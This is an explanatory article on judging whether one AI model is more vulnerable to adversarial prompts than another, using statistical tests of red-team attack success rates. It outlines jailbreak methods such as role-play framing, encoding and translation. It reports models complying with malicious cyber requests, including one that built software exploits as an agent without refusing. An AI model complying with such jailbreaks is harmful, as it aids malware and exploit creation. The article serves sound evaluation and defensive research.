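# Telling Which of Two AI Models Is More Vulnerable to Adversarial Prompts

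## What a red-team result shows and what people conclude from it

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines red teaming as structured testing, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. Attacks on language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, usually consist of text. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building malware, and testers look for wordings that get the models to comply anyway.

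Red teams used to report mostly examples of what went wrong. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) observes that red teams increasingly also report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that worked. When two models each have an ASR, people compare the two rates and conclude that one model is more vulnerable or less safe than the other.

### From a prompt to a percentage

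An attack starts from a base request, which plainly states the harmful thing the attacker wants. A well-trained model will usually refuse a direct request for help with a phishing website, for example. So the tester disguises the request, perhaps by framing it as role-play, encoding it, or translating it into a language that the developer's safety training barely covered. The result is an adversarial prompt, an input written to make a model do something its developer meant it to refuse. This kind of attack is popularly called a "jailbreak". Testers can turn one base request into any number of adversarial prompts, and they often have a second language model write them.

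The model under attack then produces a response. Most language models pick their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a prompt on one try and fully comply with the same prompt on the next. Each prompt therefore has a prompt-level success probability against a given model, which is the chance that it succeeds on a single try. Trying the prompt once isn't enough to measure this probability.

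A judge then decides whether the response counts as a success. The judge may be a person but is more often another language model or a simple rule, such as checking for a stock refusal phrase. Each attack is scored 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the ASR is the number of 1s divided by the number of attacks. Judges make mistakes, and *When Scanners Lie* (2026) reports that vulnerability scores can move by up to 33% in either direction depending on the evaluator. For now, we will assume the judge makes no mistakes.

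In a hypothetical test, models A and B each answer the same 400 adversarial prompts once. A model "fails" on a prompt if the attack succeeds and "holds" otherwise.

| | B fails | B holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 56 | 64 | 120 |
| A holds | 32 | 248 | 280 |
| Total | 88 | 312 | 400 |

Model A's attack success rate (ASR) is 30% (120 of 400 prompts), and model B's is 22% (88 of 400). The models had different outcomes on 96 prompts, called discordant prompts. Only A failed on 64 of these, and only B failed on the other 32.

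People who look at such a table tend to come away with one of these statements:

- The judge counted more successful attacks against A than against B in this test (a description).
- A has the higher attack success probability, over all the prompts of this kind that one might have used (an inference).
- The next adversarial prompt will succeed against A and not against B (a prediction).
- A is less safe than B (an evaluation).

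Each of these four statements needs more support than the one above it, even though they sound like the same finding. The description needs only the records, because 120 is more than 88 whatever anyone later learns about A and B. It is also a very small claim, covering 400 prompts with one response to each.

### What the 30% is an estimate of

The inference from a red-team result is about something nobody has observed. Chouldechova and colleagues explain this with a clinical trial in which researchers randomly assign patients to the standard treatment or a new one and follow them for three years. In the trial, 40% of patients survive on the standard treatment and 65% on the new one. The new treatment does better among these patients, but a doctor reading the trial wants to know what three-year survival would be across the whole patient population under each treatment. Statisticians call that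 unknown quantity the estimand, and the observed 65% is an estimate of it for the new treatment.

The estimand behind an ASR is the attack success probability: the chance that an attack succeeds over a stated population of prompts, under stated conditions. In symbols, simplified a little from the same paper:

α = Pr[ s(L(x)) = 1 ], with x drawn at random from D

D is the prompt population, the wider set of adversarial prompts that the tested ones are supposed to be a sample of. L(x) is model L's response to prompt x, and s is 1 if that response actually meets the criterion for success and 0 otherwise. α is each prompt's probability of success, averaged over D. The 30% and 22% are estimates of α for model A and model B.

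An ASR of 30% can't be interpreted until someone specifies the terms in the formula. The choice of D, for example, can change the result. If the 400 prompts all come from a public collection of year-old disguises, B's 22% may mostly reflect its developer's training against that collection, and newly written attacks might give quite a different figure. Testers write, collect or generate adversarial prompts rather than sampling them at random, so the evaluator has to justify any claim that the prompts represent a wider population.

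The success rate also depends on the number of attempts allowed. An attacker who gets ten tries at each request will succeed more often than one who gets a single try against the same model. A larger sample would not make a ten-try rate for A comparable with a one-try rate for B. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against this kind of mismatch with the example of comparing three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on the new one.

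Attack success rates also depend on what counts as a success. Evaluators can reasonably disagree about whether to count a response that opens with a stern warning and then complies, or one that complies but gets the technical details wrong. If two evaluations treat these cases differently, their attack success rates measure different things.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a current example of how an evaluation specifies these details. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, and covers a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. To test responses to malicious cyber requests, CAISI used 30 single-message prompts, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorized purpose. It ran them plain, and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, selected separately for each model. A response counted if model graders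 scored it "fully compliant". The jailbreak figure therefore estimates how often a model complies when the attacker already knows which of those jailbreaks works best on that model. That is useful to know, but the invented test estimates something different, because A and B face identical prompts.

Even with every blank filled, the same results can be used to compare two models on the prompts tested or on similar prompts in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The margin of error is wider for the broader universe because it has to allow for the luck of which questions ended up in the benchmark. As a result, some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed set but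 not across the universe, as NIST's *New Report* on the publication points out. The same could be true of A and B. If testers reran the 400 prompts many times, A might reliably do worse on them, but that wouldn't settle whether A does worse on adversarial prompts of that kind in general. To answer that, testers need a defensible population of prompts and a significance test to check whether luck alone could produce a gap of 32 prompts in 400.

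### What a known probability leaves open

Even if the inference is correct and A does have the higher attack success probability, the prediction about the next prompt does not follow, as the example of a coin shows.

Someone with an unfamiliar coin doesn't know its bias or how the next toss will land. Tossing it many times will help her estimate the bias. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) includes a simulation of a fair coin in which three runs of 100 tosses gave 40, 58 and 47 heads, while a run of 10,000 gave 50.07% heads. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses, so going from 10 tosses to 1,000 cuts it tenfold, but another 1,000 cuts it only by a further factor of 1.41. With enough tosses, she can still get as close to the true bias as she likes.

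Someone who learns that a coin is fair is no longer uncertain about its bias, but the next toss is as uncertain as before. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of a coin that has been flipped a thousand times. The person who flipped it knows far more about the coin than a newcomer does and can estimate the odds of the next flip better, but that flip is still just as random.

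Repeatedly tossing a coin of unknown bias reduces parameter uncertainty, which in a red-team test is uncertainty about the attack success probabilities. It shrinks as testers try more prompts. Outcome variability remains even when the probabilities are known exactly, because results still vary from prompt to prompt and from response to response. Machine-learning texts often call the two epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, distinguishes inferential uncertainty (how precise an estimate is) from outcome variability (how predictable an individual outcome is) and reports that even experts confuse them.

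If the 400 prompts are independent draws from the population, the standard error (the typical error) of model A's 30% success rate is about 2.3 percentage points. Testing 40,000 prompts would reduce it to about 0.23 points, leaving almost no parameter uncertainty. But if the probability is indeed 30%, the next prompt from the population would still have a 30% chance of succeeding against A.

The coin is a slightly misleading model because every toss uses the same coin, whereas adversarial prompts differ. An ASR of 30% could come from prompts that each succeed three times in ten, or from a mixture in which 30% of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do. NIST gives a similar example from ordinary benchmarks. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of word problems about small tables and a set of logic questions. The models were more consistent when repeating the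 same table problem than when repeating the same logic question, but their scores varied more from one table problem to another. So how much outcome variability remains depends on what the forecaster knows. A tester who has tried a particular prompt fifty times against A may be able to predict the prompt's next result with near certainty, unlike someone who has only the overall rate.

The prediction about A and B is harder still, because it concerns both models at once. If their attack success probabilities are exactly 30% and 22%, the chance that the next prompt beats A alone could be anywhere from 8%, if every prompt that beats B also beats A, to 30%, if no prompt beats both. The exact figure depends on how much the models' failures overlap, which the table shows but the two percentages don't. In the test, A failed while B held on 64 prompts (16%), B failed while A held on 8%, and both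 failed or both held on the remaining 76%. Forecasting "A fails, B holds" for every prompt would therefore have been wrong 84% of the time, even though A clearly has the higher ASR.

### From "more vulnerable" to "less safe"

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red teaming as a form of measurement, describes the usual conclusion that a model with an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.12 is safer than one with an ASR of 0.31. This conclusion is a forecast of what will happen in use, when real attackers send their own requests. The forecast only has to be roughly right about the total number of failures, not about each prompt. But it has to apply beyond the tested population, and someone then has to decide which failures matter.

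The ASR doesn't help with that, because it counts every success equally. If the 64 prompts that beat only A drew out insults, and the 32 that beat only B drew out working malware, most people would worry more about B. Chouldechova and colleagues note the same problem in the clinical trial, where a treatment with better three-year survival might have worse side effects or cost far more, so even a perfectly known survival rate isn't enough to decide which treatment is better. They also imagine an evaluator who counts a response as undesirable whenever it contains the word "hibiscus", a criterion that is precise and perfectly measurable but has nothing to do with safety. A similar problem arises in practice when a model refuses to discuss any sensitive subject, legitimate or not. It will have a very low ASR, but as Stanford AIMS Lab points out, some of that apparent robustness is over-refusal.

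Published comparisons differ in how far their conclusions go beyond their data. SecurityWeek reported that Cisco ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on 50 prompts from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful behaviors. All 50 succeeded against DeepSeek's model, and 26% succeeded against OpenAI's o1. That gap is too large to attribute to luck. But the testers also suggested that DeepSeek's cost-efficient training methods may have compromised its safety mechanisms, and comparing finished models from different companies offers very little support for a claim about causes. NIST stayed closer to its evidence in a later evaluation. It called DeepSeek's models "far more susceptible to jailbreaking attacks" than US ones because the most secure DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for US reference models. That inference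 is solid as long as it is limited to the technique and type of request tested.

The GLM-5.2 assessment shows how much misuse risk a prompt-based rate can miss. The model refused most of the malicious cyber requests, even with the best public jailbreak, but it never refused on ten tasks in which it worked as an agent to build software exploits step by step. GLM-5.2 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and remove the refusals. CAISI therefore treats the prompting results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

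## Testing whether two attack success rates really differ

In the hypothetical test, 32 more attacks succeeded against model A than against model B. Some gap would probably have appeared even if both models had the same attack success probability, because the counts depend on which 400 prompts were used. A significance test compares the observed gap with its standard error, which is the typical size of the gaps that chance alone produces. The methods below differ mainly in how they calculate the standard error.

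All the calculations treat the 400 prompts as independent draws from one prompt population. If many prompts are rewordings of the same few base requests, the standard errors are too small.

### Treating the two rates as separate samples

The simplest method pretends that A and B faced unrelated sets of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas. When every prompt scores 1 or 0, a rate p measured on n prompts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which comes to 2.29 percentage points for A and 2.07 for B. Independent errors combine as squares, so the standard error of the gap is

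√(2.29² + 2.07²) = 3.09 points.

The gap of 8 points is 2.59 times that. Statisticians call this ratio z. If the two probabilities were equal, z would land outside ±1.96 in only 5% of tests, which is the usual threshold for calling a result statistically significant, and outside ±2.59 in about 1%. The 95% confidence interval, the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 1.9 to 14.1 points. (The "95%" describes the procedure: across many repeated tests, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true gap.)

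So even the crudest test, an unpaired one, finds a difference between A and B. It is the right test when the evaluators used different prompts on each model. But A and B answered the same 400 prompts, and an unpaired test doesn't use that fact.

### What pairing gains

A paired comparison scores each prompt by the difference D between the two models' results. D is +1 if only A fails, −1 if only B fails, and 0 if the models agree. The average of D over the test is (64 − 32)/400, the same 8 points as before. Miller's paired standard error is the standard deviation of the 400 values of D divided by √400.

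That standard deviation is easy to get from the table. D² equals 1 on every discordant prompt and 0 on every other prompt, so its average is the share of discordant prompts, 96/400 = 0.24. Then

Var(D) = 0.24 − 0.08² = 0.2336

SE = √(0.2336/400) = 2.42 points.

Now z is 3.31, and the 95% interval narrows to between 3.3 and 12.7 points. Without pairing, the testers would have needed about 650 prompts per model instead of 400 to get the same precision.

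The gain comes from prompts that are hard for both models to resist. The variance of any difference can be written as

Var(D) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The first two terms are 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 and 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.1716, and the unpaired test uses only their sum, 0.3816. The covariance measures how much more often the models fail together than they would if their failures were unrelated. Unrelated failures would coincide on 0.30 × 0.22 = 6.6% of prompts, but A and B both failed on 14%, so the covariance is 0.074. Subtracting it twice gives 0.2336 again. If the testers happened to pick an unusually strong batch of prompts, both rates would rise, and the gap between them would change much less.

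Miller then splits each score into the attack's success probability on that prompt and the randomness of the response. The randomness in A's response is independent of the randomness in B's, so the covariance depends only on how the two models' success probabilities vary together across prompts. Pairing therefore helps whenever the same prompts tend to succeed against both models. Miller expects this to hold even for unrelated models and calls the extra precision "free".

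In red teaming, pairing may not always reduce the standard error. Suppose the testers tuned half of the prompts against A and the other half against B. Prompts that succeed against one model might then tend to fail against the other. The covariance between the two models' results could then be negative, which would make the paired standard error larger than the unpaired one. The paired standard error would still be the correct one to use.

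How much pairing helps depends on how similar the models are. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compare models with compressed versions of themselves. They calculate that ignoring the pairing inflates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2 for a typical pair, with accuracy of about 50% and disagreement on about 10% of items. Different models agree on fewer items. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) looked at 40 comparisons between small open models from a public leaderboard and found that a paired test needed 2.15 times fewer questions at the median. Sometimes pairing hardly matters. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six small models on 1,497 shared questions and found that 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly with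 pairing and 5 without.

### Counting only the discordant prompts

The 56 prompts that beat both models add equally to both rates, so they cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other:

α_A − α_B = P(only A fails) − P(only B fails).

If the two attack success probabilities are equal, then a discordant prompt is equally likely to be one that beats A or one that beats B, like the toss of a fair coin. In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar built a test on this fact. The question becomes whether 96 tosses of a fair coin could plausibly have split 64 to 32. McNemar's statistic is

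z = (64 − 32)/√96 = 3.27,

which corresponds to a p-value of 0.0011. (It is slightly smaller than the paired z of 3.31 because McNemar's test calculates the variance as if there were no gap, giving 0.24 instead of 0.2336.)

That p-value relies on a bell-curve approximation to the coin tosses, whereas the exact test uses the binomial distribution. The chance of 32 or fewer heads in 96 fair tosses is 0.0007, and doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided split in the other direction gives p = 0.0014. Kübler and colleagues don't double it, because they only want to know whether compression has made a model worse. Testers comparing A and B could skip the doubling only if they had decided before the test to check only whether A was more vulnerable.

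Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the exact test. They calculated how often each version would wrongly find a difference in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact test is meant to keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%, but its rate barely exceeded 3% even with 100 pairs, so it misses real differences that it could have caught. The ordinary version exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though it never went above 5.4%. They recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It never exceeded 5% in their scenarios, and it gives p = 0.0010 for A and B.

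This choice doesn't change the conclusion about A and B, but it can when the p-value is close to the threshold. In one of Fagerland and colleagues' medical examples, 16 of 161 patients changed for the better and 6 for the worse, and the p-value is 0.033 with the ordinary test and 0.053 with the exact one. Kotawala also found that the p-value for the gap between two models on a language benchmark of 10,042 questions was 0.049 or 0.054, depending on the version. It is therefore better to choose a version before looking at the results.

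McNemar's test doesn't measure the size of the gap between two attack success rates. If the prompts on which the models disagree split 64 to 32, the p-value is the same whether there were 400 prompts in total or 4,000, though with 4,000 the rates differ by only 0.8 points. Kübler and colleagues show that deleting every item on which the models agree leaves the strength of the evidence unchanged, and they suggest dropping such items to save money. That's sensible for detecting a difference, but those items are still needed to estimate its size.

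### The p-value and the probability that A is more vulnerable

The American Statistical Association defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed (quoted in full in Etz, *What does the ASA statement on p-values mean for psychology?*). For A and B, the statistical model is that the two attack success probabilities are equal. The exact p-value of 0.0014 means that if they were equal, about 14 in every 10,000 tests with 96 discordant prompts would split at least as unevenly as 64 to 32.

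The calculation assumes that the models are equally vulnerable, so 0.14% should not be read as the chance that they are, or 99.86% as the chance that they differ. The Association's statement explicitly rejects this reading, according to the list of principles in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016). The mistake is common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found it even among people with advanced statistical training.

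Calculating the probability that A has the higher rate requires a Bayesian approach, which starts with a prior, a statement of what seemed plausible before the test, and updates it with the data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this approach for evaluations partly because it gives that probability directly, whereas classical methods treat the true rates as fixed and assign them no probabilities.

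The calculation for A and B is short. Every prompt falls into one of four cells (both fail, only A fails, only B fails, neither fails), and the four cells have unknown probabilities that add up to 1. A Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty about such a set of probabilities. The version written Dirichlet(1, 1, 1, 1) treats every possible set as equally likely, and updating it just means adding the observed counts:

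Dirichlet(1 + 56, 1 + 64, 1 + 32, 1 + 248) = Dirichlet(57, 65, 33, 249).

Bowyer and colleagues use this update for the four cells of a classifier's hits and misses. For paired models they use a more elaborate simulation, but the four-cell update works there too. An analyst can draw thousands of sets of probabilities from the updated distribution, subtract B's rate from A's in each one, and count how often the result is positive. The probability that A has the higher rate can also be calculated exactly here, because it depends only on the balance between the two discordant cells. That balance follows a Beta(65, 33) distribution, which gives a probability of 99.95%. The gap has a 95% probability of lying between about 3.2 and 12.7 points. Only a Bayesian interval has this meaning, though many people read confidence intervals the same way.

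The remaining 0.05% is exactly half of the mid-p value, but this match depends on the prior, so it doesn't show that misreading p-values is harmless. The flat prior gives no weight to the possibility that the two rates are exactly equal, which may be unreasonable if, say, B is A with a minor update unrelated to safety. Suppose an analyst had started with a 50% probability that the rates were exactly equal, and otherwise considered every balance between the discordant cells equally likely. The split of 64 to 32 is about 27 times more probable if the rates differ than if they are equal, so this analyst would end up with a probability of about 3.5% that the rates are equal, which is 25 times the exact p-value. The probability that A is more vulnerable would be about 96%, which is still high but well short of the 99.95% under the flat prior.

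Both figures are about the underlying rates, not about the next prompt.

### When only the two percentages are published

Developers often publish an attack success rate for each model but no results for individual prompts. Readers then can't run the paired test, because many different tables of paired results are consistent with rates of 30% and 22%. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general limits for two success rates measured on the same items. The share of items on which both succeed is at most the smaller rate and at least the sum of the rates minus 1, or zero if that is negative.

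For A and B, these limits give the range of 8% to 30% mentioned earlier for the share of prompts that beat A alone. They also bound the paired result:

| Prompts that beat both | Beat only A | Beat only B | Standard error (points) | z | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no overlap) | 120 | 88 | 3.58 | 2.23 | 1.0 to 15.0 |
| 26 (unrelated failures) | 94 | 62 | 3.10 | 2.58 | 1.9 to 14.1 |
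| 56 (as observed) | 64 | 32 | 2.42 | 3.31 | 3.3 to 12.7 |
| 88 (full overlap) | 32 | 0 | 1.36 | 5.90 | 5.3 to 10.7 |

The gap is significant in every row, so a reader who had only the two percentages and the number of prompts could have concluded that A's rate was higher without knowing how the failures overlapped. But if A's rate had been 27% instead of 30%, z could have been anything from 1.4 to 4.6 depending on the overlap, and the percentages alone would not have shown whether the gap was significant.

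Most reanalyses assume that the two models' failures are unrelated, as in the table's second row. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, used an unpaired test to compare the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, because nobody had released the individual answers. Chandrahas calls this conservative, meaning that a paired test could only have found more significant gaps. That is a reasonable assumption for exam questions, since some are harder for every model. It's less safe for attacks that testers have tuned to particular models. The table's first row shows what happens when the assumption fails, and a cautious reader of red-team results can use it as the worst case.

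If the evaluators also publish a paired p-value, readers may be able to work out the missing table of paired outcomes. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) applies the exact McNemar test to two variants of the same 100 attack prompts. Against one model, 52 attacks succeeded in the first variant and 28 in the second, with p = 3 × 10⁻⁶. An unpaired test on those rates gives only about 4 × 10⁻⁴. For the exact test to give 3 × 10⁻⁶, about 26 prompts must have succeeded only in the first variant and about 2 only in the second.

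The overlap matters for more than precision, because two models with an attack success rate of 22% each could fail on the same 88 prompts or on two completely different sets of 88. A company that replaced one with the other would see no change in the rate, but every attack that worked on the new model might be one the old model had resisted. *What's the Harm?* (2022) deals with the same problem in the study of medical and other treatments, where a treatment with no average effect may still help some people and harm just as many others.

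In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but in 128 of those they got different items right. Evaluators could keep the two percentages from hiding such differences by also publishing how many attacks succeeded against both models, only the first, only the second, and neither.

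### How many prompts a comparison needs

The power of a test is the chance that it will find a significant difference when a difference of a given size really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a paired test at the 5% significance level, the number of prompts needed is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(D) / gap².

At the share of discordant prompts seen between A and B, detecting a gap of 8 points takes about 290 prompts, so the test of 400 was large enough. Detecting a gap of 3 points at the same share takes about 2,100. Halving the gap quadruples the number of prompts needed, and red teams rarely have thousands of independent adversarial prompts. With 400 prompts, the smallest gap that the test would detect 80% of the time is about 6.9 points. It would miss a true gap of 3 points roughly three times out of four.

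Miller's version of the formula breaks Var(D) into parts:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / gap².

Here ω² is the variance, from prompt to prompt, of the difference between the two models' success probabilities. σ_A² and σ_B² measure the randomness of individual responses, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of responses collected per prompt. Collecting more responses per prompt shrinks the σ terms but not ω². In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one response per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5, but more responses could never lower it below about 6.6. The test of A and B collected only one response per prompt, so we can't tell how much of the 0.2336 comes from ω² and how much from the σ terms.

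Miller also calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, far fewer than 2,100. The number is lower because Miller's example assumes no randomness in the responses and a correlation of 0.5 between the models. An evaluator who scores a single response per prompt as 1 or 0 can't count on either assumption.

Kotawala describes Miller's sample-size formula as unpaired, but Miller states that it assumes a paired analysis and includes the covariance in ω². Kotawala rightly warns against a shortcut, though. Several popular power calculators give the sample size for two separate groups, and users may be tempted to multiply that by one minus the correlation between the models. The result is too small by a factor of about two when the models are close. For A and B, whose correlation is 0.39, the shortcut gives 143 prompts instead of 287.

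Precision depends on how often the models disagree, so one gap can be much stronger evidence of a real difference than another measured on the same number of items. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, gives an example. One change to a system improved accuracy by 3.0 points and another by 3.5 points on the same number of questions. The 3.0-point gain was the stronger evidence because the systems with and without that change disagreed on far fewer questions.

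Small tests often have too few discordant prompts to detect a real difference. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, includes exact power calculations for McNemar's test. With 15 discordant pairs, the test reaches 80% power only if the true split is at least 84 to 16. Detecting a 75 to 25 split with the same power takes about 30 discordant pairs. The split between A and B was 67 to 33, which takes about 70. At 24% discordance, getting that many pairs requires the 290 prompts calculated above.

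Kotawala assesses published comparisons by dividing the number of items tested by the number the sample-size formula requires to detect the observed gap with 80% power. For A and B the ratio is 400/287, or 1.4. The ratio was below 1 for 11 of the 40 leaderboard comparisons, including all those with gaps of 2 points or less but none with gaps above 5 points. A result that only just reaches significance has a ratio of about one half. If the true gap is as large as the observed one, a repeat of that test would reach significance about half the time.

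### When the test finds no difference

If the testers had used only 100 prompts and the results had kept the same proportions, 14 prompts would have succeeded against both models, 16 against only A, 8 against only B and 62 against neither. The rates would still be 30% for A and 22% for B, but the exact McNemar p-value would be 0.15, and the paired interval would run from about −1.5 to 17.5 points. It would be a mistake to report that the models are equally vulnerable, because the data are compatible with a gap of 17 points as well as with no gap, and the flat-prior calculation would still put the probability that A has the higher rate at about 95%.

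To show that two models are about equally vulnerable, testers need an equivalence test. They first declare a margin, the largest gap in either direction that they would consider unimportant. Then they run two one-sided tests (TOST), one for whether the gap is above the lower end of the margin and the other for whether it is below the upper end. If both succeed, the models count as equivalent within that margin. In practice, testers can check whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin. For A and B, that interval runs from 4.0 to 12.0 points, so testers can't call them equivalent within 5 or even 10 points.

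Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had declared a numerical margin in advance. In one example, two compressed versions of the same model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 math problems, yet 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points with 80% power would take 2,730 problems.

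Even 2,730 problems is too few, because Singh's formula only allows for the estimate missing the margin on one side. When the true gap is zero, the estimate can miss on either side, so a test with 2,730 problems would show equivalence only about 60% of the time. Reaching 80% power takes about 3,800. Two models that disagree as often as A and B would need about 5,100 prompts to show equivalence within 2 points, or about 820 within 5 points, even if their underlying rates were identical.

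Two rates can differ significantly and still be close enough to pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, compared how well 12 models did in the two languages. McNemar's test found a significant difference for four models, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed an equivalence test with a generous margin of 10 points. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which measures how the software wrapped around a model changes its scores on safety benchmarks, uses a margin of 2 points, on the grounds that a smaller difference would be unlikely to affect a decision about deployment. One wrapper had a statistically significant effect that was still within 2 points. On individual benchmarks, only 4 of 12 comparisons passed the equivalence test.

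The right margin depends on how serious the failures are, which can't be determined statistically, but testers should always choose it before seeing the results. Otherwise, a tester could pick 15 points and call A and B equivalent, even though the same data show that A is more vulnerable.

### Comparing more than two models

Red-team reports often compare several models, and each added model increases the chance of a false positive because there are more pairs to test. Four models make 6 pairs, and nine make 36. If four models were equally vulnerable and the 6 tests were independent, each at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The tests aren't independent, since each model appears in several pairs. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and found at least one false positive in 19% of runs,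 still almost four times the intended 5%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. It reduced the false-positive rate in that simulation to 4.2%. If A and B were two of four models, their exact p-value of 0.0014 would become 0.009, still well below the 0.05 threshold. If they were two of nine, it would become 0.051 and just miss the threshold.

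Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the full number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. If one of the other 35 pairs had a smaller p-value that passed, the p-value for A and B would be multiplied by 35 instead of 36, and would narrowly pass at 0.0499. When a result is this close to the threshold, it matters little which side it falls on.

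Correcting for multiple comparisons changes the conclusions people can draw from real rankings. Of the 5 pairs that differed significantly among Mandujano Reyes's six models, only 3 remained significant after correction for all 15 comparisons. One of those 3 narrowly missed the corrected cutoff under a different but equally defensible statistical model (p = 0.0034 against a limit of 0.0033). In Chandrahas's reanalysis of nine models, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant after Holm's correction for all 36 pairs. These gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 points on 14,042 questions, and each would have been significant in an unpaired test without the correction.

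Correcting for more comparisons also raises the number of prompts needed. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons roughly doubles that number and raises the count of leaderboard pairs with too little data from 11 to 14.

Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with a single overall test of whether any of the models differ, and comparing pairs only if that test finds a difference. For scores of 1 and 0, one suitable choice is the Friedman test, which ranks the models on each question and checks whether some rank consistently higher. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) takes this approach, applying a Friedman test to attack success rates across categories of harm and then Bonferroni-corrected tests to the pairs.

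The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the evaluators made or could have chosen to report, including the ones they left out. A red team that tests nine models and publishes only the most striking pair has still made 36 comparisons. Readers can correct for the other 35 only if the report states how many models the team tested.

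## Predicting what new adversarial prompts will do

After the test of 400 prompts, an analyst with a flat prior is 99.95% sure that model A has the higher attack success probability. Someone choosing between the models may care more about whether a new prompt will succeed against only A, only B, both or neither. For that, they can use a predictive probability, which is the probability of a future observable result, averaged over the remaining uncertainty about the underlying rates.

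### One new prompt

The flat-prior calculation ended with a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the possible rates given the test results. For A and B it was Dirichlet(57, 65, 33, 249), with one number for each of the four possible results on a prompt. To predict the next prompt, the analyst considers every possible set of four rates, works out what each set implies for the next prompt, and averages the answers, weighting each set by its posterior probability. For the result "only A fails", this is

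Pr(only A fails next | data) = ∫ θ p(θ | data) dθ = E[θ | data],

where θ is the unknown share of prompts in the population that beat only A. The integral is simply the posterior mean of θ. For a Dirichlet distribution, each mean is one of the four numbers divided by their total, which here is 404.

| Result on the next prompt | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 57/404 | 14.1% |
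| Only A fails | 65/404 | 16.1% |
| Only B fails | 33/404 | 8.2% |
| Neither fails | 249/404 | 61.6% |

These are almost the same as the shares in the test, because the flat prior only adds one imaginary prompt to each cell.

So the analyst can be nearly certain that A is more vulnerable and still expect the two models to get the same result on about three new prompts in four. When the results differ, A is the one that fails about two times in three. A's greater vulnerability amounts to about 8 extra failures per hundred prompts, which is hard to notice from a single prompt. People often expect such a difference to be much more visible than it is, as Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman found in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*.

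More testing would barely change this forecast. After 40,000 prompts with the same proportions of outcomes, the chance that the next one makes only A fail would be 16.0% instead of 16.1%. A different prior would barely change it either. The analyst who started with a 50% probability that the two rates were exactly equal would give 16.0% for "only A fails" and 8.3% for "only B fails".

### When uncertainty about the rates matters

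The forecast for a single yes-or-no result depends only on the posterior mean, not on how wide the posterior is. Two forecasters with the same posterior mean will therefore give the same forecast, even if one has barely tested the model and knows less about it than the other, who has tested it thoroughly.

Suppose two analysts are each testing a model. The first has done little testing, and her posterior for the attack success probability is a Beta(3, 7) distribution, which is wide and has a mean of 30%. The second has done a lot, and his posterior is Beta(300, 700), which is narrow and has the same mean. Both should give the next prompt a 30% chance of succeeding. The first analyst thinks the true rate could easily be 15% or 45%, but for one prompt these possibilities average out to 30%.

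The analysts' forecasts start to differ when they predict two prompts. The chance that both prompts succeed is the average of θ² over the posterior, which equals the square of the posterior's mean plus its variance. This chance is 10.9% for the first analyst and 9.0% for the second. If the first new prompt succeeds, the first analyst will raise her estimate for the next from 30% to 36%, while the second will barely change his.

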